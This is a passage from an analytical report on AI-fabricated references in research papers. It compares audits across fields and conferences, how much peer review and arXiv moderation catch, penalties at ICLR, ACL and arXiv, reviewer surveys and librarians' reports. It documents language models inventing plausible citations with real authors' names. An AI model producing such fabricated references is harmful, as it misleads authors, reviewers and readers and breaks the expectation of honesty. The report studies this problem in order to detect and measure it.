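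Differences in definition probably explain less. Russinovich and colleagues count works that do not exist and references whose author lists are substantially wrong, but ignore differences in year or venue and minor variations in names. GPTZero also counts real papers with invented authors, so both totals mix fabricated and altered references. But GPTZero's human checkers could excuse an error that looked like a person's mistake, while RefChecker's rule depends only on how much the author list differs, whoever caused the error. The mismatches in the computing-education audit show that a wrong author list can have many innocent causes.

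False alarms could also matter, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that a paper has 40 references and that software wrongly flags each one with the same small probability, independently of the others. If the average number of wrong flags per paper is $\lambda$, the share of papers with at least two is approximately

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

This reaches 5% when $\lambda$ is about 0.36, or about one wrong flag per 110 references. At that rate, the software would report one paper in twenty even if there were no fakes. In practice, wrong flags tend to cluster in the same papers, so a lower rate might be enough to reach 5%.

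In the study of the language-technology conferences, the software wrongly flagged at least 0.4% of all references before people checked its flags, about half the rate needed to explain RefChecker's result. The software that Xu and colleagues built, which also fell back on web searches, wrongly flagged about 0.08%. At that rate, fewer than one paper in a thousand would have two false alarms by chance. RefChecker's use of web searches makes it more like the second system, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of its result. Checking about 200 of its NeurIPS flags by hand would settle much of this question.

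The table shows how each team's choices affected its figure.

| Audit | Papers | What counted | Checked by people | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million biomedical papers, 2023–26 | Work found in no database | Validation on 500 records | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | Invented work, or details a model seems to have changed | All 100 listed | 1.05% |
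| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from eight AI and security venues, 2020–25 | Title untraceable or seriously wrong | All flagged references | 1.61% (2025) |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 5,225 on computing education, 2021–26 | No record after repeated searches, plus false details | All 464 candidates | 2.3% (Technical Symposium 2026) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 on language technology, 2024–25 | No such work, or two important details wrong | All flagged papers, up to the first fake | 2.59% (2025) |
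| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at four AI and security conferences | No such work, or substantially wrong authors | Software verdicts, called "likely" | About 5% with at least two (NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025) |

The biomedical figure may be the lowest partly because the audit omitted references without identifiers, so this table doesn't show that doctors check their references more carefully than computer scientists.

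### Errors before language models

Authors made many mistakes in references long before chatbots existed. Systematic reviews cited by Topaz and colleagues found that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error. Most are presumably errors such as wrong page numbers or misspelled names, which still let a reader find the work.

One cause is that authors copy references from other papers without reading the cited works. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that a substantial fraction of citations are copied this way, which spreads one person's mistake to others. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in BibTeX entries, the ready-made reference records common in computing, without checking them. Someone who does this will also copy a fabricated reference. Topaz says other papers have already cited some of the fakes his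 team found, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

References to works that do not exist also predate language models, but they were much rarer than ordinary errors. Topaz and colleagues found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023. This is probably the best available baseline, since most papers published that year would have been written before chatbots were common, but it may be too high. If the software's roughly 360 false alarms were spread evenly over all 2.5 million papers, they would account for about 1.5 of those four, and the true increase since 2023 would be larger than the twelvefold rise the team reported.

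The audits of computing papers are less consistent. Xu and colleagues' average of 0.89% for 2020 to 2024 is more than half their rate for 2025. If the older errors continued at the same pace, they would account for most of the bad references in 2025. But the average includes 2023 and 2024, when some authors were already using language models, so the rate without language models is probably lower. Sakai and colleagues' rate for 2024 was only about a ninth of the 2025 rate, which suggests that nearly all their cases are new. But they caution that a fake reference doesn't prove that its author used a language model, because reference managers and Google Scholar can also supply bad entries.

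### How fakes are spread across papers

Most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references, but a few contain many. In the biomedical audit, CIDRAP reports that 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers (91%) had one or two, and 246 had at least three. At NeurIPS, GPTZero listed 22 papers with one fake, 25 with two, and one each with 4, 5, 6 and 13. The last four contained 28 of the 100 fakes. Russinovich and colleagues also found a small group of papers with five or more, and likely fakes even in award-winning papers.

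The worst biomedical case that Topaz and colleagues describe is a 2025 paper comparing surgical techniques for redirecting urine after bladder surgery. Of the 30 references they could check, 18 were fabricated. Each fake matched the paper's narrow subject, listed real urologists as its authors and was dated 2023 or 2024.

Ansari thinks that authors with one or two fakes in their NeurIPS papers used AI cautiously, to fill gaps or polish references, while the four with more relied on it heavily. The counts don't show this, because someone who took all 30 references from a model that invents 5% of them would typically end up with one or two fakes, and so could a cautious author who asked a much worse model for three references. The count also depends on how many fakes the author found and deleted before submitting. Four papers are too few to show that there is a separate group of heavy users.

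Of the 100 fabricated references GPTZero found, 78 were in a paper with at least one other, so a reader who finds one fake has good reason to check the rest of the paper's references.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected biomedical papers by the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue in a commentary on the audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate when a paper has one or two incidental fakes, many of which he thinks are honest mistakes. He would retract a paper when the fakes are central to its conclusions.

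This depends on which references are key, meaning that a main conclusion depends on them. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, criticised Topaz's team for not separating key references from the rest. Without that distinction, we don't know how many of the 4,046 fabricated references support a medical conclusion and how many are background reading.

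## What share of fabricated references peer review stops

Audits of published papers count only the fabricated references that peer review missed. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports untraceable references in up to 6% of the papers at some 2025 conferences and concludes that current review processes are unlikely to catch them. Better evidence comes from comparing manuscripts before and after review, and from conference organisers' accounts of which fakes they removed and how they found them. In older experiments, researchers planted errors in manuscripts to see how many each reviewer would notice. None of this evidence directly measures how often reviewers catch fabricated references, but it narrows the plausible range.

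### The audit of 111 million references

In May 2026 Zhao and colleagues published the largest study of the question so far. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv, the social-science archive SSRN, and a 10% sample of recent journal articles in PubMed Central. Their software searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A search of Google Scholar found some of the rest.

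In that last step, the researchers also accepted a title if several papers had cited it, even if Google Scholar had no record of the work itself. This keeps real works that the databases index poorly from being counted as fabricated, but an invented paper can also pass if enough authors have cited it.

The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues count the excess over that earlier level as hallucinated. By August 2025 it had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They calculated a total of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 by assuming that these trends continued to the end of the year.

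The rate of fabricated references was slightly higher in PubMed Central than on bioRxiv, whereas one would expect it to be lower if journals removed most of them. This is weak evidence, because most of the journal articles come from different authors and fields than the preprints. The least influential tenth of journals had markedly more fabricated references and the most influential tenth markedly fewer, but across the tenths in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

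#### Moderation at arXiv

arXiv's moderators, with help from automated tools, decide whether a manuscript is fit to appear on the site. This is a much lighter check than peer review. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references passed moderation, which means that moderators stopped about 21%.

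A short calculation shows how much of that 21% any rejection would have achieved. Let $r$ be the share of all submitted references that are in rejected manuscripts. If those manuscripts have 4.5 times the usual rate of fakes, the share of fakes stopped is

$$\frac{4.5r}{4.5r + (1-r)}$$

This equals 21.2% when $r$ is about 5.6%, assuming that both published figures cover the same period. If moderators had rejected the same number of manuscripts at random, they would have stopped 5.6% of the fakes. They actually stopped nearly four times as many, probably because fakes tend to appear in weak manuscripts that moderators would have rejected anyway. Author inexperience may be part of the reason. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers.

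#### From preprint to journal

Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references in the preprints were still there after publication. They conclude that current journal practices do not reliably contain the problem.

Subtracting 85.3% from 100% gives 14.7%, but this could be lower than the share of fabricated references that journals stop and higher than the share that reviewers notice.

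The comparison leaves out preprints that no journal published. Some of them failed peer review, which kept their fabricated references out of journals. If fakes are more common in weak manuscripts, as they are on arXiv, the missing preprints probably contained more than their share. As an illustration, suppose that preprints contain 100 fakes, 33 of them in preprints that journals never publish. If 14.7% of the other 67 were removed, about 57 would survive, so the whole process would have stopped 43%. However, some preprints are never submitted to a journal, so peer review didn't stop the fakes in those.

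Selective venues can stop a large share of fabricated references without anyone checking them, because they reject most submissions. ICLR, a leading AI conference, accepted 27.4% of its submissions for 2026. If its reviewers had ignored the references, and papers with fabricated ones were otherwise as good as the rest, rejections alone would have stopped about 73% of the fabricated references.

Authors also cut references to save space or when rewriting passages, and copy editors query entries they cannot trace. Any fake that disappears in this way counts towards the 14.7%, so reviewers must have caught fewer. A useful comparison would be how often sound references disappear between preprint and publication. If revision removed 10% of those, only about 5% of the fakes would have disappeared because they were fake. Authors can also add fabricated references during revision, sometimes because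 a reviewer asked for more citations. The 85.3% covers only references already in the preprint, so it excludes these and understates how many fabricated references the published versions contain.

The third complication is that an unmatched reference may be real. Nobody has a reason to remove a sound reference just because a database lacks it, so any such references in the sample would raise the survival rate. If half of the unmatched references were real and 95% of those survived, about 76% of the fabricated half would have survived and 24% would have disappeared. Corrections lower the survival rate, because when a copy editor fixes a garbled title, the unmatched reference seems to vanish even though the cited work exists.

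Journals probably stop more than 14.7% of fabricated references, mostly by rejecting papers for unrelated reasons. Reviewers of papers that are eventually published probably identify fewer than 14.7% of the fabricated references in them, unless many of the unmatched references were real.

### Before and after review in language technology

Sakai and colleagues, who audited the language-technology conferences, made a similar comparison. Authors submit most papers for these conferences to a shared reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review, and some make their submissions public as preprints. The researchers ran the same software on these preprints and calculated the share with at least one unmatched reference.

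| Submission round | Conference | Public submissions (%) | Accepted papers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | NAACL 2024 | 15.9 | 13.5 |
| February 2024 | ACL 2024 | 23.8 | 14.0 |
| June 2024 | EMNLP 2024 | 29.4 | 15.0 |
| February 2025 | ACL 2025 | 30.3 | 17.7 |
| May 2025 | EMNLP 2025 | 24.3 | 18.8 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that peer review filters out such papers "to some extent". The gap is consistent, but it is weak evidence about fabricated references, because people checked only the accepted papers by hand, and nine in ten of those with an unmatched reference contained no fabricated references. The software may also have made more errors on submissions, because review copies at these conferences have line numbers in the margins, which could confuse a program that reads scanned pages, and because authors often tidy their bibliographies for the final version.

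Papers with four or more unmatched references are a better guide, since about three quarters of such accepted papers contained a fake. Across the three 2025 rounds, 43 of 3,097 public submissions (1.4%) had four or more. In 2024 and 2025 together, 77 accepted papers had four or more. Even if all 77 were from 2025, they would be only 0.7% of that year's 10,606 papers. Such papers were therefore about twice as common among submissions as among accepted papers.

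This difference could have arisen without reviewers noticing any fabricated references. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that low-quality submissions may contain more fabricated references and be rejected for other reasons. They also had only the submissions whose authors opted in to disclosure, 16% to 26% of the total, and could not tell whether authors with bad references were more or less likely to opt in. The accepted papers include workshop papers, many of which may have been reviewed separately.

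### Who found the fakes at ICLR and ACL

Two conferences removed hundreds of papers with fabricated references in their 2026 rounds. Organisers at both used software to find the references and people to confirm that they were fabricated.

#### ICLR

In November 2025 ICLR announced that it was desk-rejecting papers with hallucinated references, which means rejecting them without a full review. At that stage, the conference relied on its area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise reviewers, to find these papers. Organisers planned to use software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text to choose which papers the area chairs should examine, but the conference would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false reference.

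GPTZero scanned ICLR submissions, and its chief executive, Edward Tian, told Fortune (2026) that the company had found 50 hallucinated citations that reviewers had missed. Tian said ICLR then hired GPTZero to check future submissions. He has a commercial interest in the claim that reviewers miss fakes.

ICLR's later retrospective, from March 2026, describes a more direct search. Software extracted the references from the submissions and looked them up in several databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references, and the program chairs, who run the selection, then checked all of them again. At least three people examined each flagged paper. Authors could appeal rejections.

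*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) collects 807 of the references that the chairs identified, from 647 desk-rejected submissions. Those submissions make up 3.3% of ICLR's 19,525 valid submissions and would account for 83% of its 779 desk rejections. The dataset averages 1.25 references per paper, compared with about two in GPTZero's list from NeurIPS. One confirmed fake was enough to reject a paper, so the chairs may not have recorded any others. They also rejected papers for "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", so some of the 807 are probably altered references.

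Software found the false references in these 647 papers, and people checked its results. ICLR has not published a separate count of how many the ordinary reviewers had noticed. But its reviews are public, so anyone could read those of the desk-rejected papers and count how many mention a false reference. Each ICLR submission received about four reviews on average, so there would be well over 2,000 to read if all 647 papers had reached that stage. This would be an easy way to estimate the reviewers' catch rate, although it would exclude fakes that the software had also missed.

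#### ACL

ACL 2026 comes closest to showing both what reviewers catch and what they miss at a single conference. In its statement on the rejections, ACL reports that reviewers found "many" non-existent references and that organisers desk-rejected those submissions. Organisers later ran an automated check on the final versions of the accepted papers. Senior programme committee members examined every reference the software flagged and confirmed non-existent references in more than 100 papers.

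So some reviewers do look for fabricated references, or at least recognise them, but "many" could mean 30 papers or 300. If reviewers missed 100 affected papers, they would have caught a third of the total by catching 50, or three quarters by catching 300. Both shares are maximums for the given count, because they leave out any fakes that the software missed and papers that reviewers rejected for other reasons without noticing the fakes.

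However, organisers checked the final versions, and authors revise their papers after acceptance. Some of the fabricated references may have been added at that stage, too late for reviewers to catch them. Comparing each of the 100 or so papers with its submitted version would show how many were.

#### A check on the published counts

Desk-rejection counts also bear on how common fabricated references are in print. Stringhini and Blackburn report in *Is This the Real Life?* that the chairs of USENIX Security 2026 desk-rejected 21 of 1,181 first-round submissions (1.8%) for citing non-existent papers. But Russinovich and colleagues estimated that about 5% of the previous year's published papers had at least two likely fake references. One would expect fabricated references to be more common in submissions than in published papers.

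The chairs may have missed many fakes, or authors may have become more careful after the problem attracted attention. Russinovich and colleagues' broader definition, which includes badly wrong author lists, may also explain part of the gap. Running both methods on the same submissions could test this.

### Penalties

Submitting a paper with hallucinated references violates ICLR's code of ethics, and the conference rejects the paper. The same rule applies to reviewers, and ICLR may reject the papers of a reviewer who posts a very poor review with invented references or false claims. Reviewers also use language models, and an author might add an invented reference from a review to the paper.

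ACL first announced that it would desk-reject the accepted papers with non-existent references. After a meeting with the association's executive, it decided that the papers must instead go through the normal resubmission process, so they presumably still lost their places at the conference.

arXiv's penalty lasts longer. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer-science section, announced it on the social network X. As the librarian Aaron Tay points out, it did not appear on a formal arXiv page, though Dietterich also explained the policy to *Nature*. Authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check a language model's output face a one-year ban. Hallucinated references count as such evidence, as do leftover remarks from a chatbot. According to Research Information, Dietterich argued that with such evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

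arXiv officials have given different accounts of what happens after the ban. According to Dietterich, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept any later paper before arXiv will take it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after the suspension, and that arXiv will require peer-reviewed work only in some cases. That requirement typically ends after three such papers. Either way, arXiv would rely on journals and conferences to vet these authors, and journals often publish fabricated references.

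arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, as long as they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it lets the collaboration identify and discipline the person who posted the paper, though arXiv may also suspend that person. Sigurðsson says that suitable tools exist, but testing them and putting them into use takes a lot of work, and they soon become outdated as AI systems change and users adapt.

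Researchers disagree about whether authors should be penalized for fabricated references. Stringhini and Blackburn regard such references as scientific misconduct because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. They also question whether the rest of a paper with false references can be trusted. Sakai and colleagues oppose punishing authors after acceptance. They point out that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two papers cited. In another case, a wrong arXiv number for a real paper on AI safety spread to hundreds of later citations.

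An author with entries like these may not have used a language model, but may still have cited a paper without opening it. A rule that punishes authors for not checking a reference can be fair wherever the reference came from, but a one-year ban seems harsh for one copied entry when so many authors admit to copying references unchecked. Sakai and colleagues would rather give authors a tool to check references before they submit, and ask for corrections when only a few are wrong.

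Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, before ICLR began its mass rejections and arXiv announced its ban. Authors may now check their references more carefully, and organisers certainly use more software to check them, so a smaller share of fabricated references could be getting through today than in their study.

### Trials with planted errors

Medical journals ran several trials with planted errors before language models existed. The errors in the trials below were flaws in study design, analysis or interpretation, not invented references.

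In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. Reviewers who recommended rejection identified an average of 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance 17%. The average weighted by group size is about 34%. Two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results didn't support the paper's conclusions.

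Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted, to test whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they must sign their reports. Neither made a clear difference. Of the 420 reviewers, 221 responded, and they commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 of the same journal's reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them three papers with nine major and five minor errors each. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a small effect.

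| Trial | Reviewers | Planted errors | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues (1998) | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | 34% of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues (1998) | 221 | 8 weaknesses | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues (2008) | 607 | 9 major, 5 minor in each of three papers | 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors (29% to 33%) |

Individual reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious flaws. Three reviewers who each found 30% independently would together find 66%, or less if they tended to notice the same flaws. Reviewers may also have noticed more flaws than they wrote down, since someone who has found two fatal errors has little reason to list the rest.

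Individual reviewers probably catch a smaller share of fabricated references than of methodological flaws. Looking for a flaw such as biased randomisation is a central part of the job, and a careful reader can spot it in the text itself. To expose an invented reference, the reviewer has to stop reading and search for it. But the search takes little expertise and usually gives a clearer answer than a judgement about study design. A reviewer who looked up every reference could find nearly all the fakes, while even a very diligent reviewer may miss a flawed analysis for lack of statistical knowledge.

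Researchers could estimate the share of fabricated references that reviewers catch by planting one in a manuscript and sending it to 200 reviewers. If 10% of them caught it, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. Planting five in each manuscript would give less than five times as much information, because a reviewer who finds one will probably check the others.

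## How reviewers decide which references to check

Without an experiment like that, the best evidence on why reviewers miss fabricated references comes from asking them how they work. Two studies did this in 2026, mainly among computer scientists. Xu and colleagues ran a survey alongside their audit of conference papers. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined conferences' reviewer guidelines, interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203.

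Fang and colleagues describe in detail how reviewers pick which references to check. They asked mostly about checking whether a cited work supports the claim, and very little about checking whether it exists, but a reviewer has to pick a reference before doing either.

### What conferences ask of reviewers

Fang and colleagues chose eight leading venues in AI and human-computer interaction and obtained the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six. Most include a question about whether the paper cites enough earlier work to show what is new. Only ICLR, which rejects papers with hallucinated references, encourages reviewers to look up cited works, and its guidelines don't specify which ones or how many. None of the six explains how to check that a citation supports its claim or how to respond to a misleading one.

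Of the 203 people surveyed, 188 said they look at the guidelines before reviewing. Half of these (95) had never seen citation checks mentioned, 79 had seen a brief mention, and only 14 (7.5%) had seen detailed instructions.

Reviewers who read guidelines more closely also reported checking citations more often. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that even vague guidelines shape what reviewers do. It seems more likely that conscientious people do both, since guidelines with almost no instructions on citations can hardly have taught anyone to check references.

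### Which references reviewers look up

All 12 interviewees described checking references selectively. One said he put novelty first and would overlook flaws in the related work if the idea was new enough. Another said that a paper may have a hundred citations, but only three to five really matter. Interviewees looked up the works that authors compared with their own method or used to show a gap in earlier research. They tended to skip background citations if the argument around them sounded reasonable. One said she looked up references mainly to learn about the subject rather than to check whether they were right.

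In the survey, Fang and colleagues divided citations into seven types by purpose. Respondents rated each type on five-point scales for how important it was, how thoroughly they checked it when they did not know the cited work, and how much effort they put into it. The table shows the odds of a higher rating than for background citations, converted from the study's statistical model. For example, the odds of a higher checking rating were 3.6 times as high for citations of methods as for background citations. An asterisk marks results that could not be distinguished from those for background citations.

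| Purpose of the citation | Importance | Checking | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method the authors used | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Data for comparison | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Other relevant work | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Theory or equation the authors used | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Work the authors criticise | 1.3* | 1.3* | 1.7 |
| Other data | 1.6 | 0.9* | 1.3* |
| Background | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reviewers are most likely to check citations of methods and least likely to check citations of background and "other data". These odds don't measure how many references a reviewer looks up, but few respondents said they check nearly all citations of unfamiliar work. Years of reviewing experience made no measurable difference to checking.

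This order makes sense for someone judging a paper's argument, because a false reference for the method would do more harm than one in the opening paragraph. But it also means reviewers are most likely to miss a fabricated reference in a background passage. It isn't clear what share of fabricated references appear in such passages.

### What gets in the way

Fang and colleagues asked what makes it hard to check whether citations support the claims. Respondents could choose several answers:

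| Obstacle | Share of 203 respondents |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 87.7% |
| Finding the relevant passage in the source | 63.1% |
| Mental effort | 47.3% |
| Unfamiliar field | 43.3% |
| No access to the cited paper | 40.4% |
| Unclear why the authors chose the source | 36.9% |

Most of these obstacles would not prevent a reviewer from checking whether a paper exists, since that doesn't require reading it, having access to it or knowing the field. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025) notes that searching for the exact title in quotation marks is often enough.

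Time limits how many references reviewers can check. Papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, had about 15 references on average in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. At 30 seconds per search, checking 80 references would take 40 minutes per paper, and reviewers usually have several papers to read.

When Fang and colleagues asked which tools respondents would like, 72 wanted help finding the relevant passage in a source, and only 15 (7.4%) wanted a tool that checks whether the source exists. The question was about support for claims, so this probably understates the demand for existence checks.

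Reviewers are also less willing to report what they notice in unfamiliar fields. One interviewee avoided strong criticism in areas where he wasn't confident. A reviewer who can't find a reference in such an area may assume that their search missed it.

### Skimming the reference list

Xu and colleagues asked 30 reviewers whether they check the reference section. Seven said they check it carefully, 18 skim it and five don't look at it. Xu and colleagues report that 76.7% of reviewers do not check references thoroughly, but that figure combines the last two groups, and most of the reviewers it covers do at least skim the list.

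Twenty-eight of the 30 reviewers look for important work that the authors failed to cite, while only ten check whether the cited papers exist. A fabricated reference on the right topic could reassure a reviewer who is looking for gaps. Only two reviewers said they frequently click on a reference's DOI, a permanent link to the published work, to verify that the work exists, and 15 rarely or never do. Nineteen ignore references to papers in other languages or assume they are valid.

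Twenty-four of the 30 (80%) had never suspected a submission of containing fake references, but many of them may never have received one that did. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 1.61% of papers from 2025 had an untraceable or seriously wrong reference. At that rate, someone who reviewed 20 papers would have a 28% chance of receiving at least one such paper. Submissions probably contain more fakes than published papers, but even a reviewer who looked up every reference could easily have found none.

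The 44.4% figure for taking no action on a suspicious reference is a share of 108 answers from all respondents, not a share of people, because some chose more than one answer. The question was about papers already in print. The figure combines 40 answers to verify the reference privately and do nothing more with eight to ignore it. Of the remaining answers, 36 were to contact the editors or conference chairs and 24 were to contact the authors.

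People may act differently when they are reviewing a submission. When asked how they would react to several incorrect or fake citations in a paper (for example, more than five), 56 of 94 respondents said they would reject it immediately and 38 said they would ask for an explanation. The question offered no option to do nothing, and nobody measured what respondents actually do.

### How far to trust the surveys

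Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people tend to overstate their diligence. Xu and colleagues see a sign of this in their data, since 86.7% of AI users said they always verify references from AI tools, while 41.5% of all respondents admitted pasting in reference records without checking them. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because two thirds of those who admitted it said they did so rarely, and the records needn't have come from an AI tool.

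Fang and colleagues emailed 6,455 authors of recent papers, and only 226 (3.5%) completed the survey. People who care about citations were probably more likely to answer, which would make reviewers look more careful than they are. The survey also excluded researchers in China, because the gift cards offered as payment were unavailable there, so it missed many AI researchers. Fang and colleagues recruited their 12 interviewees through their own contacts, and seven were PhD students.

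Xu and colleagues' sample of reviewers is so small that chance could shift the 76.7% figure by about 15 percentage points either way. They recruited partly through social media, so they can't calculate a response rate. Neither survey is a good guide to reviewing in medicine or law.

The two surveys agree that reviewers check references selectively and rarely prioritize checking whether a reference exists. This is the most reliable finding, because any exaggeration would probably make reviewers seem more thorough.

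### What a reader can notice without searching

Reviewers who don't look up every reference rely on something in the text to prompt a search. Knowing the literature helps them most. Someone who has worked on a narrow question for ten years knows most of the papers on it and would notice an unfamiliar one by a close colleague.

Odd author names are another cue, but few of the fakes in GPTZero's NeurIPS list are as obvious as the one credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe". Obvious fakes may be more common in submissions, since the list includes only fakes that reviewers missed.

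A reference can also look suspicious because it fits its claim too well. A language model often invents a title to suit the sentence it has just written, so the title may repeat the claim almost word for word. A urologist reviewing the bladder-surgery paper with 18 fabricated references might have wondered why so many recent papers on its exact question were unfamiliar. But real references often fit just as well, because authors search for papers that support their point. No one seems to have tested how well this cue works.

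A source's type and date can also help a reviewer choose what to look up. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* found that 78% of references to journal articles were fabricated, compared with 12.9% of references to books. Models also invent recent papers far more often than old ones. Neither feature is evidence against a particular reference, since most real papers also cite recent articles.

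#### Experiments without a search engine

There is little direct evidence on how well experts can identify a fake reference by reading it. The closest experiment is *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology* (Abani, Volk et al., 2023). The researchers had ChatGPT write abstracts and introductions on three subjects on which colleagues had recently published papers, and asked it for fictitious references. Thirteen board-certified veterinary neurologists then compared each ChatGPT text with the real paper, without using the internet or books.

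From the abstracts alone, four of the 13 identified the ChatGPT version for each of two subjects, and seven did so for the third, which they knew best. After they read the introductions and reference lists, the numbers rose to nine, nine and ten.

This suggests that references help, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the introductions. If all 13 neurologists had guessed at random, nine or more would have been right about 13% of the time, so nine is weak evidence of skill. They also knew that one text in each pair was artificial, which a reviewer doesn't know. All 13 co-authored the study.

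The reviewers' comments are more informative than their scores. One neurologist chose correctly only because the references had "generic" names, such as Davis, Johnson and Smith, but still thought the list looked potentially legitimate. The neurologist also found the references hard to assess because the subject was outside their own research. Newer models are better at using the names of real specialists, so looking for generic names probably helps less now.

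Other experiments have tested titles. In 2010 the physicist David Simmons-Duffin wrote a program that generates titles of imaginary papers in theoretical physics, and a game in which players pick the real title from a pair. According to Futility Closet's *True and False* (2023), players had been right 59% of the time after 750,000 guesses, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The game showed the most confusing real titles more often, which lowered the score. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons (2016) got 18 out of 20 right, partly because the program sometimes used too many buzzwords. That is only one player, but the score fits the idea that knowing the field helps.

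Doctors in a *BMJ* study rated 73% of real paper titles as plausible and 48% of AI-generated ones, according to the website OverSixty. The titles imitated the journal's humorous Christmas issue, so the figures may not apply to ordinary papers. If they did, a reviewer who looked up every title that seemed implausible in a paper with 40 references, one of them fake, would check about 11 references. The reviewer would have a 52% chance of finding the fake, compared with 28% from checking 11 at random.

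Confidence does not seem to make reviewers more reliable. In *Confidence without consensus?*, a 2026 study of urology abstracts, reviewers could not reliably distinguish AI-written abstracts from human ones, and the more confident ones did no better. The study did not test references.

#### Why many fakes give no cue

None of these cues helps with a well-formed fake in a field the reviewer doesn't know. For example, GPT-4.1 attributed an invented marketing article to Chitturi and Raghunathan. A marketing specialist might notice that they had never written it, but a statistician reviewing the same paper would see two plausible names, a real journal and a title on the right subject. In the 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, all the fabricated references named real journals, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

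Even a specialist may have no reason to check the references in a background passage. The claims there are often true and familiar, such as that a disease is common or a method is popular, and the reviewer's verdict doesn't depend on them. Sakai and colleagues add that fakes often appear among genuine references, which make the whole list look sound. They consider it almost infeasible for reviewers working outside their own field to find fakes by hand in the time they have.

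Reviewers may become more suspicious as they hear about fakes. One interviewee told Fang and colleagues that the problems at ICLR had made him more worried about AI-generated references. Another had hardly thought about the issue two years earlier. But Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers who lose faith in citations may put less effort into checking them. In their survey, reviewers who trusted citations more also checked them more, though this could equally be because people who check find most citations to be sound.

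### What librarians see

Librarians regularly catch invented sources because readers ask them to find the documents. According to 404 Media, the reference librarian Eddie Kristan has received requests for nonexistent books since late 2022. These requests increased in 2025, after newspaper supplements printed an AI-generated summer reading list with fake titles attributed to real authors. Librarians in Michigan also report more such requests, according to WCMU's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026).

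In Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT wrote 15% of the reference questions her library receives by email. Only some of those questions include invented sources. Falls adds that it is much harder to prove that a unique record, such as a letter in an archive, does not exist. A published article should appear in databases and in the journal's own contents pages, but an unpublished document may be listed only in one archive's catalogue.

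The International Committee of the Red Cross, which keeps a large archive, has warned that AI tools may invent catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents, Futurism reports. According to Gizmodo, Falls suggests that some people don't seem to believe her library staff when they say a source is fake.

Whether anyone catches a fabricated citation depends largely on whether someone wants to read the source. A librarian who is asked for the source has to search for it, and the failed search exposes the fake, but a reviewer can finish a review without opening any of the references.

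### Whose job is it?

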